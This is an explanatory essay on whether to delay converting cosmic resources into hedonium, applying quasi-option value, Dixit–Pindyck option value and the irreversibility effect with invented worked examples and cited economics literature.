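# When to hold matter back from conversion into optimized experience: quasi-option value and the irreversibility effect

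## What is the decision about converting matter into optimized experience?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much positive experience as possible per unit of resources. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, introduced the word for computing hardware that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that yields the most pain. Some people write "utilitronium" instead, but according to the *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that term can be broader and cover whatever a utilitarian considers ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences. Nobody has made hedonium, and according to another post on the site, *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, nobody has drawn up a blueprint for it either.

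The decision is whether to convert a very large stock of matter and energy, possibly whole galaxies, into optimized experience (also called hedonium) or to hold it. Conversion is permanent. Holding keeps the stock unconverted so that somebody can choose its use later. The stock could also go to an alternative use, such as lives of a familiar kind, whose value does not depend on any disputed theory.

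### Why anyone would want it

Shulman addresses people who judge an outcome by its total pleasure minus its total pain, no matter whose. The Sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems use only a small part of life's share. Efficient computers could emulate those nervous systems with far less energy, and a designer could then trim the software down to the features that produce pleasure. If a civilization used even a modest share of a galaxy for such hardware, the pleasure and pain of all humans and animals on Earth would be negligible in the total.

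In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted on Stafforini's page *Hedonium*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is pleasure. It might simulate reward circuitry but leave out memory, perception and language. It might also model minds coarsely, skip the lower-level workings of neurons, replace common computations with a lookup table, or have many minds share most of their machinery. Each shortcut risks removing something that experience needs.

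In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that pleasure is what matters. On any view where value grows in proportion to resources and each parcel contributes independently, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best outcome repeats it as often as possible. They do not claim to know what that arrangement is, but it could be a planet with a history spanning epochs, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would secure one part in 20 billion of the attainable value.

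In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce describes the extreme version of this conversion, in which self-copying probes spread the optimized matter outward at close to the speed of light. He concedes that the prospect appeals to almost no one. He suggests a compromise that spares the inhabited region, because most people would not mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon. Critics use the same scenario against the theory behind it, arguing that if a universe of uniform bliss looks like a loss, then people value more than happiness.

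### What the plan takes for granted

Hedonium is worth making only if it feels something, and the main theories of consciousness give different answers for the same object.

- On computational functionalism, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) defines it, a system's computational organization settles whether it is conscious.
- On global workspace theory, in the pure form that *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes, consciousness arises wherever processes compete for access to a shared workspace that broadcasts information widely, whatever the hardware.
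- On integrated information theory, which *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* sets out, experience depends on the causal structure of the physical system itself and on how far that structure resists division into parts, a quantity written Φ (phi).
- On biological naturalism, in the summary of *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system.

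Most functionalists would say that a slab of ordinary digital chips running Bostrom's stripped-down program feels pleasure if the shortcuts left the right computation intact. A workspace theorist has some reason to doubt this, since few processes remain to compete for the workspace or receive its broadcast. However, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network of two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent workspace that already meets the theory's functional criteria. Either hedonium needs very little computation or those criteria leave something out. An integrated-information theorist would look first at the chips' causal structure, which can differ between machines running the same program. Most biological naturalists would expect the slab to feel nothing. Other positions fall in between. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports a proposal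 by Milinkovic and Aru that consciousness may need a biological style of computation, which engineers could in principle reproduce in other materials.

If the slab feels nothing, the owners have filled space with machinery that benefits no one. *P-zombie universe*, another EA Forum post, classes a galaxy of unfeeling digital minds as an existential catastrophe, comparable to losing most of what the future could have held. A commenter there points out that the metaphysics of mind does not settle whether digital minds would be conscious. David Chalmers thinks a being physically like us but without experience is possible, yet he expects a sufficiently faithful digital copy of a person to be conscious. Ned Block rejects that possibility but holds that only biological minds are conscious.

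Even if the slab does feel something, the experience might not be good. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, discusses creatures that Chalmers calls Vulcans, whose experience is like ours except that nothing in it is pleasant or unpleasant. A slab could be conscious in that way. Its experience could also be painful. Shulman's default guess is that optimized hardware could produce pleasure and pain at equal rates per unit of energy. Knutsson replies that this leaves out the resources needed to create the hardware, and that hardware for pain may take fewer resources or be easier to make. Builders who got the design slightly wrong might therefore create suffering, rather than merely fail to create pleasure.

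Philosophers still disagree about whether pleasure is all that matters. Kriegel compares Shakespeare with a Sisyphus who grins as he pushes his rock and feels exactly as fulfilled as Shakespeare does. Anyone who prefers one of these lives to the other thinks that something besides the feeling counts. Hedonists often reply that such intuitions are unreliable. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future of "happiness machines" loses almost everything if knowledge and friendship are part of a good life, while a future of rich, striving lives wastes most of its resources if only experience counts.

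The case for conversion therefore depends on several claims all being true. Suppose a person who favours conversion assigns a probability, or credence, of 0.8 to the theory of consciousness behind the design, 0.9 to the experience being pleasant if that theory is right, and 0.85 to pleasure being what matters if both of those claims are true. Her credence that all three claims are true (together, the "favoured theory") is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.6.

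Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by her credence in each. Suppose converting the stock is worth 1 if the favoured theory is right and 0 if it is wrong, the alternative use is worth 0.3 either way, and idle matter is worth nothing. These figures are invented, and the 0 for converting under a wrong theory is generous in light of Knutsson's point. Conversion then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, twice that of the alternative use. Based on this calculation alone, she should convert today.

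### What could not be undone

That sum leaves out the fact that conversion is permanent. Running the hardware uses up energy that nobody can use again. Building it destroys whatever structure the matter had before, which is little for a dead rock and a great deal for a living planet.

If the slab is conscious, switching it off may be wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that death is bad in itself and that digital beings die when their operators stop running them. This moral barrier to undoing the conversion exists only if the theory of consciousness that justified the conversion was right. If the theory was wrong, the slab contains no one to harm, and the owners could dismantle it in good conscience and salvage what is left. But as long as they are unsure, the chance that someone is in there counts against dismantling it.

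Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of clearing a primary forest for farmland. A secondary forest can grow back and may look much the same, but its ecology will differ. Owners who built general-purpose computers and left the choice of program open would also give up some options and keep others. Converting one star system out of a billion rules out very little. Launching Pearce's probes is near the other extreme. If a probe leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and its makers send a recall order one year later, the order takes about 99 years to catch up, and by then the probe may have copied itself many times.

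### The dam and the missing term

Economists faced a smaller version of this problem in Idaho, where a proposed dam on the Snake River would have permanently destroyed much of a natural environment, with consequences that nobody could fully foresee. Costello and Kolstad (2015) recount in *Mining with Environmental Risk* that cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam even after allowing for uncertainty, but the analysis left out the loss of flexibility. Leaving the river alone would let people learn more about its value before making a decision they couldn't undo.

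Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified this missing term in 1974, as did Claude Henry, separately. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* concludes that uncertainty reduces the net benefits of an environmentally costly activity "in certain important cases", and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat. The correction can be small. Costello and Kolstad stress that it only nudges a project toward postponement, and that a dam whose benefits far exceed its expected costs should go ahead. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that the term justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

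Economists developed these ideas for decisions about rivers, forests and mines. Nobody appears to have published an application to hedonium, so the one here, including its numbers, is new and deserves suspicion. Unlike a wild valley, which benefits people while they wait to decide, idle matter in the example benefits no one. The main uncertainty is also different. In the textbook dam case, it is the value of what the dam would destroy, whereas with hedonium it is mainly the value of what conversion would create.

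Economists define the value of information as the expected value of choosing after learning the facts, minus the expected value of the best choice made without them. Costello and Kolstad open with a fable in which a kingdom can mine gold for a profit of 50 billion Cubits, with a 1 per cent chance of causing 51 billion in environmental damage. Mining now has an expected value of 50 − 0.51 = 49.49 billion. A king who knew the outcome in advance would mine in the 99 good cases out of 100 and decline in the bad one, for an expected 49.5 billion. The knowledge is worth only 0.01 billion because it would change his decision in 1 case out of 100, and would then save him just 1 billion.

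By contrast, the owner of the convertible stock, if she knew the truth, would convert if the favoured theory were right and choose the alternative use if it were wrong, for an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Without that information, her best option is to convert now, for an expected value of 0.6. The information is therefore worth 0.12 to her, a fifth of the value of converting now, provided that it arrives at once and getting it uses no resources.

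In the fable, one adviser tells the king to mine, partly because the truth will take decades to emerge and the present value of the profit will shrink in the meantime. Another tells him to wait. The gold will still be there later, and under a classic result by Harold Hotelling, its value tends to rise at about the rate at which people discount the future. Costello and Kolstad agree with her, because when waiting loses almost nothing, even information of tiny value can justify it. They note that delaying a dam, by contrast, is a real loss. Whether cosmic resources are more like the gold or the dam depends on physics as much as on economics.

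### Three meanings of "option value"

Anyone who follows this literature meets the phrase "option value" in three senses, and writers do not always specify which one they intend.

Burton Weisbrod introduced the oldest concept of option value in 1964, for goods such as natural areas that people are not sure they will want to use. A person who may never visit a park might still pay something to keep it open. Economists later defined this option value as the most that people would pay in advance, minus the average benefit they can expect. The gap arises because people dislike risk. It can be positive or negative, and calculating it requires some knowledge of people's attitudes to risk. It plays no further part in the argument about conversion.

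Quasi-option value, a term from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the extra value that holding matter back has because the later choice can use new information. Judging by the owner's 0.12, even a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about expected value, should count it.

Real option value comes from the theory of investment, above all from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work of 1994. A firm that can build a factory this year or next holds something like a financial option. Building uses up the option, so the firm should count its value among the costs of building. Dixit and Pindyck measure the net gain from being free to act now or later, with learning, compared with having to choose now or never. This value is closely related to quasi-option value, but the two differ. When Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, waiting is the better choice. Quasi-option value can be positive even when acting now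 is better, because it measures a benefit of holding and leaves out part of what is lost by holding.

Quasi-option value depends entirely on the prospect of learning. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if ignorance cannot be resolved. Botanists can survey a valley while engineers wait to build, but nobody yet knows how to test whether a piece of hardware feels pleasure.

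## How does the chance to learn put a price on converting now?

The owner of the stock would give up 0.12 to know today whether the favoured theory is right. But any real answer will come later, when the stock may be worth less. Economists model this delay with two dates, now and later, and one piece of news that arrives between them.

### The value of acting and the value of holding

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the model in notation that also fits the conversion decision. The decision-maker sets x₁ to 1 if she acts now and 0 if she holds. Later she chooses x₂ in the same way, but if she has already acted, x₂ must be 1 because nobody can undo the act. Her total welfare is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), where θ is whatever she does not know at the start, such as the worth of a forest or the truth about consciousness. Traeger states u₂ in present value, so it already includes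 any loss from delay.

Acting now is worth

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)],

where E is the expected value over everything θ might turn out to be. News makes no difference to this figure, because after acting she has nothing left to choose.

The value of holding depends on what she will be able to do later:

- If she learns θ and then chooses, holding is worth Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)].
- If she can still act later but learns nothing, it is worth Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)].
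- If she never acts, it is worth Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

Learning θ changes the order of "E" and "max" because a person who knows θ can pick the best action for each case, and her expected payoff is the average of those best results. A person who learns nothing has to pick the single action with the best average across all cases. On average, she cannot do better than the informed person, who could always ignore the news and make the same choice.

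### The rule for acting now

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares acting now with never acting. The net present value of the project is NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), and the usual advice is to go ahead if it is positive. But somebody who holds today has not given the project up. Traeger divides what the comparison leaves out into two parts:

quasi-option value: QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

simple option value: SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

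Quasi-option value is what a decision-maker gains from learning if she holds matter back now. Simple option value is what she gains from being able to convert it later, even if she learns nothing. Their sum is Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the full advantage of holding now, with the chance to learn and convert later, over never converting.

She should act now if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides gives Traeger's rule that she should act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV.

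In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal odds. Postponing it multiplies both cost and payoff by a discount factor β, which is below 1. Acting now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and never acting is worth 0, so NPV is 1. Acting later without news is worth β. If the decision-maker learns the payoff before deciding, she goes ahead only in the good case and nets 3β, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 3β = 1.5β. Simple option value is therefore β − 0 = β, and quasi-option value is 1.5β − β = 0.5β.

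Waiting is better when 1.5β > 1, that is, when β > 2/3. By waiting she avoids the cost in the bad half of the cases, which saves 0.5β, but she delays an average profit of 1, which loses her 1 − β. The saving and the loss are equal at β = 2/3.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply the idea to a partly real case. A wild relative of corn grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped to get a perennial crop from it. On the paper's assumed figures, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so developers should go ahead only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the information comes from studying the plant, whether or not the land is developed. That assumption is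 shakier for hedonium, since people might learn something by building a little of it, and partial conversion also changes the mathematics.

### The running example

In the conversion decision, acting means converting the whole stock. If the owner holds, the stock sits idle, so u₁(0) = 0, and a fraction β of its potential value survives until the news arrives. The example assumes that the loss affects conversion and the alternative use equally. Her credence of 0.6 and the payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.3 are unchanged.

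- Converting now: V(1) = 0.6, as before.
- Holding until she knows the truth: Vˡ(0) = 0.72β, the value of an informed choice shrunk by the wait.
- Holding and then choosing without news: Vᵖ(0) = β × 0.6, because conversion would still look like the better bet.
- Holding and never converting: Vⁿ(0) = 0.3β, from the alternative use.

She could also start the alternative use today, for 0.3, but that is worse than converting today, so it never decides the matter.

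Quasi-option value is 0.72β − 0.6β = 0.12β, simple option value is 0.3β, and NPV is 0.6 − 0.3β. By Traeger's rule, she should convert now only if NPV exceeds the sum of the two option values, 0.42β, so β must be below 0.6 / 0.72, or about 0.833. She should therefore wait if waiting loses a tenth of the stock's value (β = 0.9), but convert now if it loses a fifth (β = 0.8).

If she ignored simple option value, she would wrongly convert. At β = 0.9, NPV is 0.33 and quasi-option value is 0.108, but simple option value adds 0.27, which brings the total value of holding to 0.378, more than the NPV.

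Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, offers another way to derive the 0.12β, as a tax on acting now that would lead someone who ignored the chance to learn to make the right decision anyway. The tax equals the expected loss in the cases where she would undo the act if she could. Here those cases have a probability of 0.4, and in each she has given up an alternative worth 0.3β, so the tax is 0.4 × 0.3β = 0.12β. Graham-Tomasi calls this the quasi-option *tax* and uses "quasi-option value" for something else, one of several disagreements over names in this literature.

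The result depends on what happens if the theory is wrong. Suppose the slab would suffer instead of feeling nothing, an outcome worth −0.5. The value of converting now falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Holding is still worth 0.72β, because she won't convert if she learns that the theory is wrong. The threshold for β drops to 0.4 / 0.72, or about 0.56, so she should hold even if waiting destroys two fifths of the stock.

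Benefits during the wait, like those a wild valley provides, also lower the threshold. If the matter could support a reversible use worth 0.05 in the meantime, she should hold whenever 0.05 + 0.72β > 0.6, so the threshold for β falls from 0.833 to about 0.76.

### A dispute over the other option value

In Traeger's notation, the Dixit–Pindyck value, which compares a free choice of date with a now-or-never choice, is

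DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

If DPOV is positive, the investor should hold. If it is zero, she should act now when NPV is positive and drop the project otherwise. When holding is best, DPOV equals QOV + SOV − NPV if NPV is positive. If NPV is negative, it equals QOV + SOV, because she would have turned down a now-or-never offer anyway.

In the running example, DPOV is 0.72β − 0.6 when β is above 0.833 and zero otherwise. At β = 0.8, the owner should convert today even though quasi-option value is 0.096. At β = 0.95, quasi-option value is 0.114 but DPOV is only 0.084. The difference of 0.03 is what she loses by converting a shrunken stock instead of a full one, leaving aside the value of anything she learns.

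Fisher (1997; journal version 2000), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the same as quasi-option value. He translated their model into the environmental one and subtracted the value of the choice without learning from its value with learning. The terms that remained were identical to quasi-option value. But each value in that subtraction is the larger of the value of converting now and the value of holding, and the other terms cancel only if holding is larger in both cases.

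*The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) disputed the claim. It split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", Vᵖ(0) − V(1), which is the effect of acting later instead of now with no new information. The postponement value can be negative, and in the running example it is −0.6 × (1 − β).

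Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, had seen the objection before it was published and thought each side had missed a case. The two values can coincide, as Fisher said, if a person would hold today even without expecting news. They generally differ if she would act today when she expects no news. Whenever β is below 1, the owner of the stock would act today without news, because she gains nothing by letting the stock shrink, so she can't rely on Fisher's equivalence.

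Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), which reworks a factory example from Dixit and Pindyck. A plant costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth 600, building next year regardless of the price is worth 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth 773. Quasi-option value is the gain from waiting to see the price rather than building next year regardless, about 227. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the gain from waiting to see the price rather than building now, about 173. The two values differ by about 55 because building next year regardless is worth that much less than building now.

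The 2015 paper recommends dropping quasi-option value for practical work. A rise in this year's profit would strengthen the case for building now and lower the Dixit–Pindyck value by the same amount, but it would not change quasi-option value. Quasi-option value alone is therefore a poor guide to the projects that are hard to judge. It also requires a fixed date for the arrival of new information, which many real decisions don't have. Traeger grants that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the simpler decision rule, but he thinks that quasi-option value together with simple option value shows the trade-offs more clearly.

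Traeger's preference for keeping the gain from news separate from the loss from delay seems right for the conversion decision. The gain depends on whether anybody can find out if the theory is true, and the loss depends on what happens to the stock in the meantime. Somebody could be an expert on one and know nothing about the other. The complaint about the fixed date is more serious, because no one can say when, or whether, the question about consciousness will be settled.

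The OECD chapter measures "quasi-option value" against the better of the two immediate choices. Whenever waiting is best, this is what Traeger calls the Dixit–Pindyck value.

### When news is worth nothing

Suppose that a wrong theory leaves the slab empty, worth 0, and that the matter has no other good use. If the owner waits and learns that the theory is right, she converts. If she learns that it is wrong, converting the matter and leaving it idle are both worth 0. Holding is therefore worth 0.6β with or without news, so quasi-option value is zero and she should convert today. The same would be true if her credence were 0.01 instead of 0.6. Graham-Tomasi states the principle for development projects that the prospect of learning should not affect a person's first decision if she could never discover that it was a mistake.

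Traeger's project avoids this because it costs 1 to carry out, and she regrets paying when the payoff is 0. In the running example the forgone alternative does the work of that cost. Calling the credence p, the value of the alternative use a, and the harm done under a wrong theory s, the running example generalizes to

QOV = β(1 − p)(a + s)

and holding wins when

β > [p − (1 − p)s] / [p + (1 − p)a].

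Both formulas apply as long as conversion would be the best choice for someone with no news. If a and s are both zero, quasi-option value is zero and the threshold is 1.

| Case | Convert now | Hold, then learn | Quasi-option value | Holding wins when β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (p = 0.6, a = 0.3, s = 0) | 0.6 | 0.72β | 0.12β | 0.833 |
| Higher credence (p = 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.965β | 0.015β | 0.984 |
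| Wrong theory means suffering (s = 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.72β | 0.32β | 0.556 |
| Suffering, and no alternative use (s = 0.5, a = 0) | 0.4 | 0.6β | 0.2β | 0.667 |
| Almost worthless alternative (a = 0.001) | 0.6 | 0.6004β | 0.0004β | 0.999 |
| Neither harm nor alternative (s = 0, a = 0) | 0.6 | 0.6β | 0 | 1 |

An enthusiast for hedonium is likely to pick the row with the almost worthless alternative. She may think that optimized experience produces a thousand times as much value from a galaxy as ordinary lives do. The alternative is then worth 0.001 on her scale, and she would refuse to lose even a tenth of one per cent of the stock to find out whether she is right. The figure of 0.3 in the running example is a substantive claim about value, and people who reject it can reject most of the case for waiting.

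They have two reasons to hesitate. The first is the possibility of suffering, which makes waiting worthwhile even if the matter has no other use. The second is that they may learn more than whether the first design works. An owner who learns that digital chips feel nothing might also learn that some other material feels pleasure, and convert the stock into that. If the second design were worth 0.9 in the cases where the first fails, holding would be worth β × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.96β, and the threshold would fall to 0.625. The enthusiast's own view of value supports waiting, because the more she thinks a well-made galaxy is worth, the more she loses by filling one with the wrong thing.

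### How good the news has to be

Zhao's lecture slides, *Real Options and Environmental Economics*, give the usual conditions for waiting to have value: the payoff is uncertain, delay brings information, and the investor can delay. The table adds the condition that another use of the stock must beat conversion in some possible state of the world. The information must also reach the owner before she commits, and enough of the stock must survive.

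In Traeger's model, the owner learns θ exactly. A real test would make mistakes, and a weak one may be worth nothing. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.3, she prefers conversion as long as her credence is above 0.3. Suppose a test is right 70 per cent of the time, whatever the true value of θ. A bad result lowers her credence from 0.6 to 0.18 / 0.46, about 0.39. She would still convert, so the test's quasi-option value is zero. Only a test that is right more than about 78 per cent of the time could change her decision. At 90 per cent, quasi-option value is 0.066β, a little over half its value when she learns θ exactly, and waiting is better than converting now only if β is above 0.90.

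Weaker evidence becomes useful when conversion could produce suffering. If the outcome is −0.5 when the theory is wrong, converting is the better bet only if her credence is above 0.53, so a bad result from the 70 per cent test would be enough to change her decision. The test then has a quasi-option value of about 0.098β, and holding is better than converting now when β exceeds about 0.80.

Her 0.6 was also the product of three credences: that the theory of consciousness behind the design is right (0.8), that the experience is pleasant, and that pleasure is what matters. Research might settle only the first. In the 20 per cent of cases where the theory is wrong, she would then save the alternative use, so quasi-option value is 0.2 × 0.3β = 0.06β. That is half of what settling all three would be worth, and waiting is better only if β exceeds about 0.91. The other half depends on learning whether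 the experience is pleasant and whether pleasure is what matters.

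## Does the prospect of better knowledge always mean converting less now?

So far the owner of the stock has had to convert all of it today or none. She could also convert part of it, say nine tenths, and decide about the rest when the news arrives. She must then choose how much to convert now, and the question is whether the prospect of learning always lowers that amount.

The expected answer is yes. Claude Henry called this the "irreversibility effect" in the title of a 1974 paper. According to this effect, someone who expects better information should do less of an irreversible act today than someone in the same position who expects none.

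### All or nothing

For a yes-or-no choice, the irreversibility effect is a theorem, and Mäler (2002) gives a short proof in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*. The prospect of news cannot change the value of converting everything now, and it cannot lower the value of holding. An owner who would hold without that prospect will therefore also hold with it, and one who would have converted may decide to hold instead.

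The same proof covers a free choice of amount if value is proportional to resources. Suppose she converts a share x today and keeps the rest until she learns the truth. In the running example her expected value is

0.6x + 0.72β(1 − x),

which is a straight line in x, so the best point is always at one end. Only when β is exactly at the threshold of 0.833 would she be willing to divide the stock, and then she would not care how.

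Fisher and Hanemann assume proportional benefits in their 1989 model for this reason, and they say they can prove their result only for a choice between no development and full development. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need to be modified when development can take any level in between. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, identifies one such conclusion: the tax that corrects a planner who ignores learning can equal the value of the information when the only choices are all and none, but the two can differ when intermediate levels are possible. He also finds that without further restrictions the irreversibility effect fails, and the tax can be positive or negative. Keeping more options open makes information more useful, but that gain has to exceed what is given up.

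### Diminishing returns

Many people doubt that a second galaxy of bliss would be worth as much as the first. Suppose the value of an outcome is the square root of the total the owner achieves, in the units of the running example, so that four times the total is worth only twice as much. This also makes her averse to risk, because she dislikes ending up with almost nothing if the theory is wrong.

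Suppose β is 0.5, so half of whatever she keeps is lost, and the alternative use becomes available only later. Each unit of matter she keeps then yields 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 from the alternative use, or 0.5 if she converts it later and the theory is right. This version of the example, like the rest of the application to hedonium, does not come from the economic literature.

If she expects no news, she never plans to convert anything later, because she could convert it today and avoid the loss. Whatever she keeps is for the alternative use, and her expected value is

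0.6√(x + 0.15(1 − x)) + 0.4√(0.15(1 − x)).

At the best x, a little more conversion gains as much in the case where the theory is right as it loses in the case where the theory is wrong:

0.6 × 0.85 / √(0.15 + 0.85x) = 0.4 × 0.15 / √(0.15(1 − x)).

Squaring both sides gives 0.2601(1 − x) = 0.024(0.15 + 0.85x), so x = 0.2565 / 0.2805, or about 91 per cent.

If she expects to learn the truth, she will convert the remainder when the theory is right and put it to the alternative use when the theory is wrong. Her expected value becomes

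0.6√(x + 0.5(1 − x)) + 0.4√(0.15(1 − x)),

and the condition for the best x becomes

0.6 × 0.5 / √(0.5 + 0.5x) = 0.4 × 0.15 / √(0.15(1 − x)).

Squaring gives 0.09(1 − x) = 0.012(1 + x), so x = 0.078 / 0.102, or about 76 per cent. The prospect of news raises the share she keeps from 9 to 24 per cent. With proportional value and the same β of 0.5, she would convert everything whether or not she expected news.

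De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, helps explain why. Someone who expects news maximizes the same function as someone who does not, plus the value of the news given what she has already done. If that added value falls as she does more today, she should do less than someone who expects no news. Here, the news is worth about 0.027 to an owner who has converted 76 per cent of the stock and 0.009 to one who has converted 91 per cent.

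News lowers x or leaves it unchanged under any curve with diminishing returns, not just the square root. The right-hand side of the condition is the same with and without news, because if the theory is wrong the remainder goes to the alternative use in both cases. News changes only the left-hand side, which is the gain from converting a little more when the theory is right. That gain is smaller with news because a unit held back would yield 0.5 instead of 0.15, and because the total is already larger, so each addition to it counts for less.

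The timing of the alternative use matters more. If she could start it today, she could put half a unit into it and convert another 0.35 units. That would yield 0.5 if the theory is right and 0.15 if it is wrong. Keeping back a whole unit and learning the truth gives her exactly the same yields, but this mixture uses only 0.85 units of matter. She would then keep nothing back, and the news would have no value to her. Keeping matter back beats the mixture only if β is above about 0.59. Someone who can divide her resources today therefore has less reason to wait.

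### Epstein's condition

The economist Larry Epstein gave a general test in 1980. Let π stand for the owner's beliefs at the later date, and let J(x, π) be the best expected value she can then achieve after converting x. The derivative ∂J/∂x is how much that value changes if she has converted slightly more. In the version of the test in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), every improvement in information lowers the best x if and only if ∂J/∂x is concave in π. If ∂J/∂x is convex, every improvement raises the best x.

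A function is concave if its graph bends downward, so that its average over scattered points is no higher than its value at their average. Better information spreads the owner's later beliefs more widely around her present ones. If her credence is now 0.6, a perfect test will move it to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, which still averages 0.6. If ∂J/∂x is concave in her credence, this spread lowers its average, so converting a little more today looks worse.

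In the square-root example, she stops at x = 0.914 because ∂J/∂x is zero there when her credence stays at 0.6. If news will move her credence to 1 or 0, ∂J/∂x at that point averages about −0.11, so she has converted too much.

Mäler uses the condition to extend Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result. He supposes that the benefits of development today and the benefits of total development later simply add up, that both have diminishing returns, and that later development cannot be lower than today's. In that case

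∂J/∂x = min{0, expected marginal benefit of development at level x}.

If the developer later wants to have developed at least x, having done so makes no difference to what she can achieve, and the derivative is zero. If she would rather have developed less, she cannot undo it, and the derivative is her expected return on the last unit, which is negative. That return is an average weighted by her beliefs, so it is linear in them. The derivative is the smaller of this linear function and zero, so it is concave in her beliefs, and the irreversibility effect holds.

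Without the bend, the prospect of better information would not change what the developer does today. It has no effect if no message could show her that she had done too much or, as Graham-Tomasi points out, if every message would. De Lara similarly notes that when benefits are additive and no constraint links the two dates, the expected change in J is a straight line in beliefs, so information does not affect the initial decision.

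Mäler also considers land that the developer can restore at a fixed cost per unit. The derivative then can't fall below minus that cost, because she would restore the last unit rather than accept a larger loss. Its graph bends downward at zero and upward at the floor, so it is neither concave nor convex, and some kinds of information raise initial development while others lower it. A developer who already expects to restore part of the land is near the floor. Further bad news can't increase her loss on the last unit, but good news would spare her the restoration, so the prospect of news encourages her to develop more. Hedonium would fit this case if its owners could cheaply dismantle a slab that turned out to feel nothing.

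### When learning means converting more

Gollier and colleagues study a good that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption so far, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. They describe two opposing effects of expecting to learn more. One effect is to favour delaying sacrifices until people know whether they need them ("learn then act"). The other is to favour consuming less now, because people who plan to adjust to the news face more risk beforehand, and a cautious society prepares for that risk ("act then learn").

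Which effect is stronger depends on two measures of how the value function v curves. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how strongly a person dislikes a gamble. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly she responds to a riskier future by saving more. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning justifies consuming less early on only if prudence is larger than twice absolute risk aversion. For a standard family of functions with a parameter γ, which includes the square root at γ = ½, better information reduces early consumption if and only if γ is between 0 and 1.

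A second invented example shows the same reversal for hedonium. Suppose the owner knows that exactly one of two designs feels pleasure and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Waiting loses nothing. Conversion uses up the matter and yields all its value at once, and returns diminish separately for value produced today and value produced later.

Without news, she divides whatever she converts evenly between the two designs, so half of it is wasted at both dates. Today and later look the same to her, and she converts half the stock today. If she will learn which design works, the matter she keeps will yield twice as much. Her best x then satisfies

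v′(x/2) / 2 = v′(1 − x).

| Value of an amount w | Risk aversion | Prudence | Converted today without news | Converted today with news expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √w | 0.5/w | 1.5/w | 50% | 33% |
| log w | 1/w | 2/w | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 2/w | 3/w | 50% | 59% |

A saver faces the same choice when the interest rate rises. Each unit saved will grow more, which is a reason to save more, but she can also reach the same future income by saving less. With the value function −1/w, value rises toward a ceiling, and each doubling of resources halves the gap. An owner with that function needs only a modest amount later, and she can get it from a smaller reserve once she knows which design works, so she converts more today.

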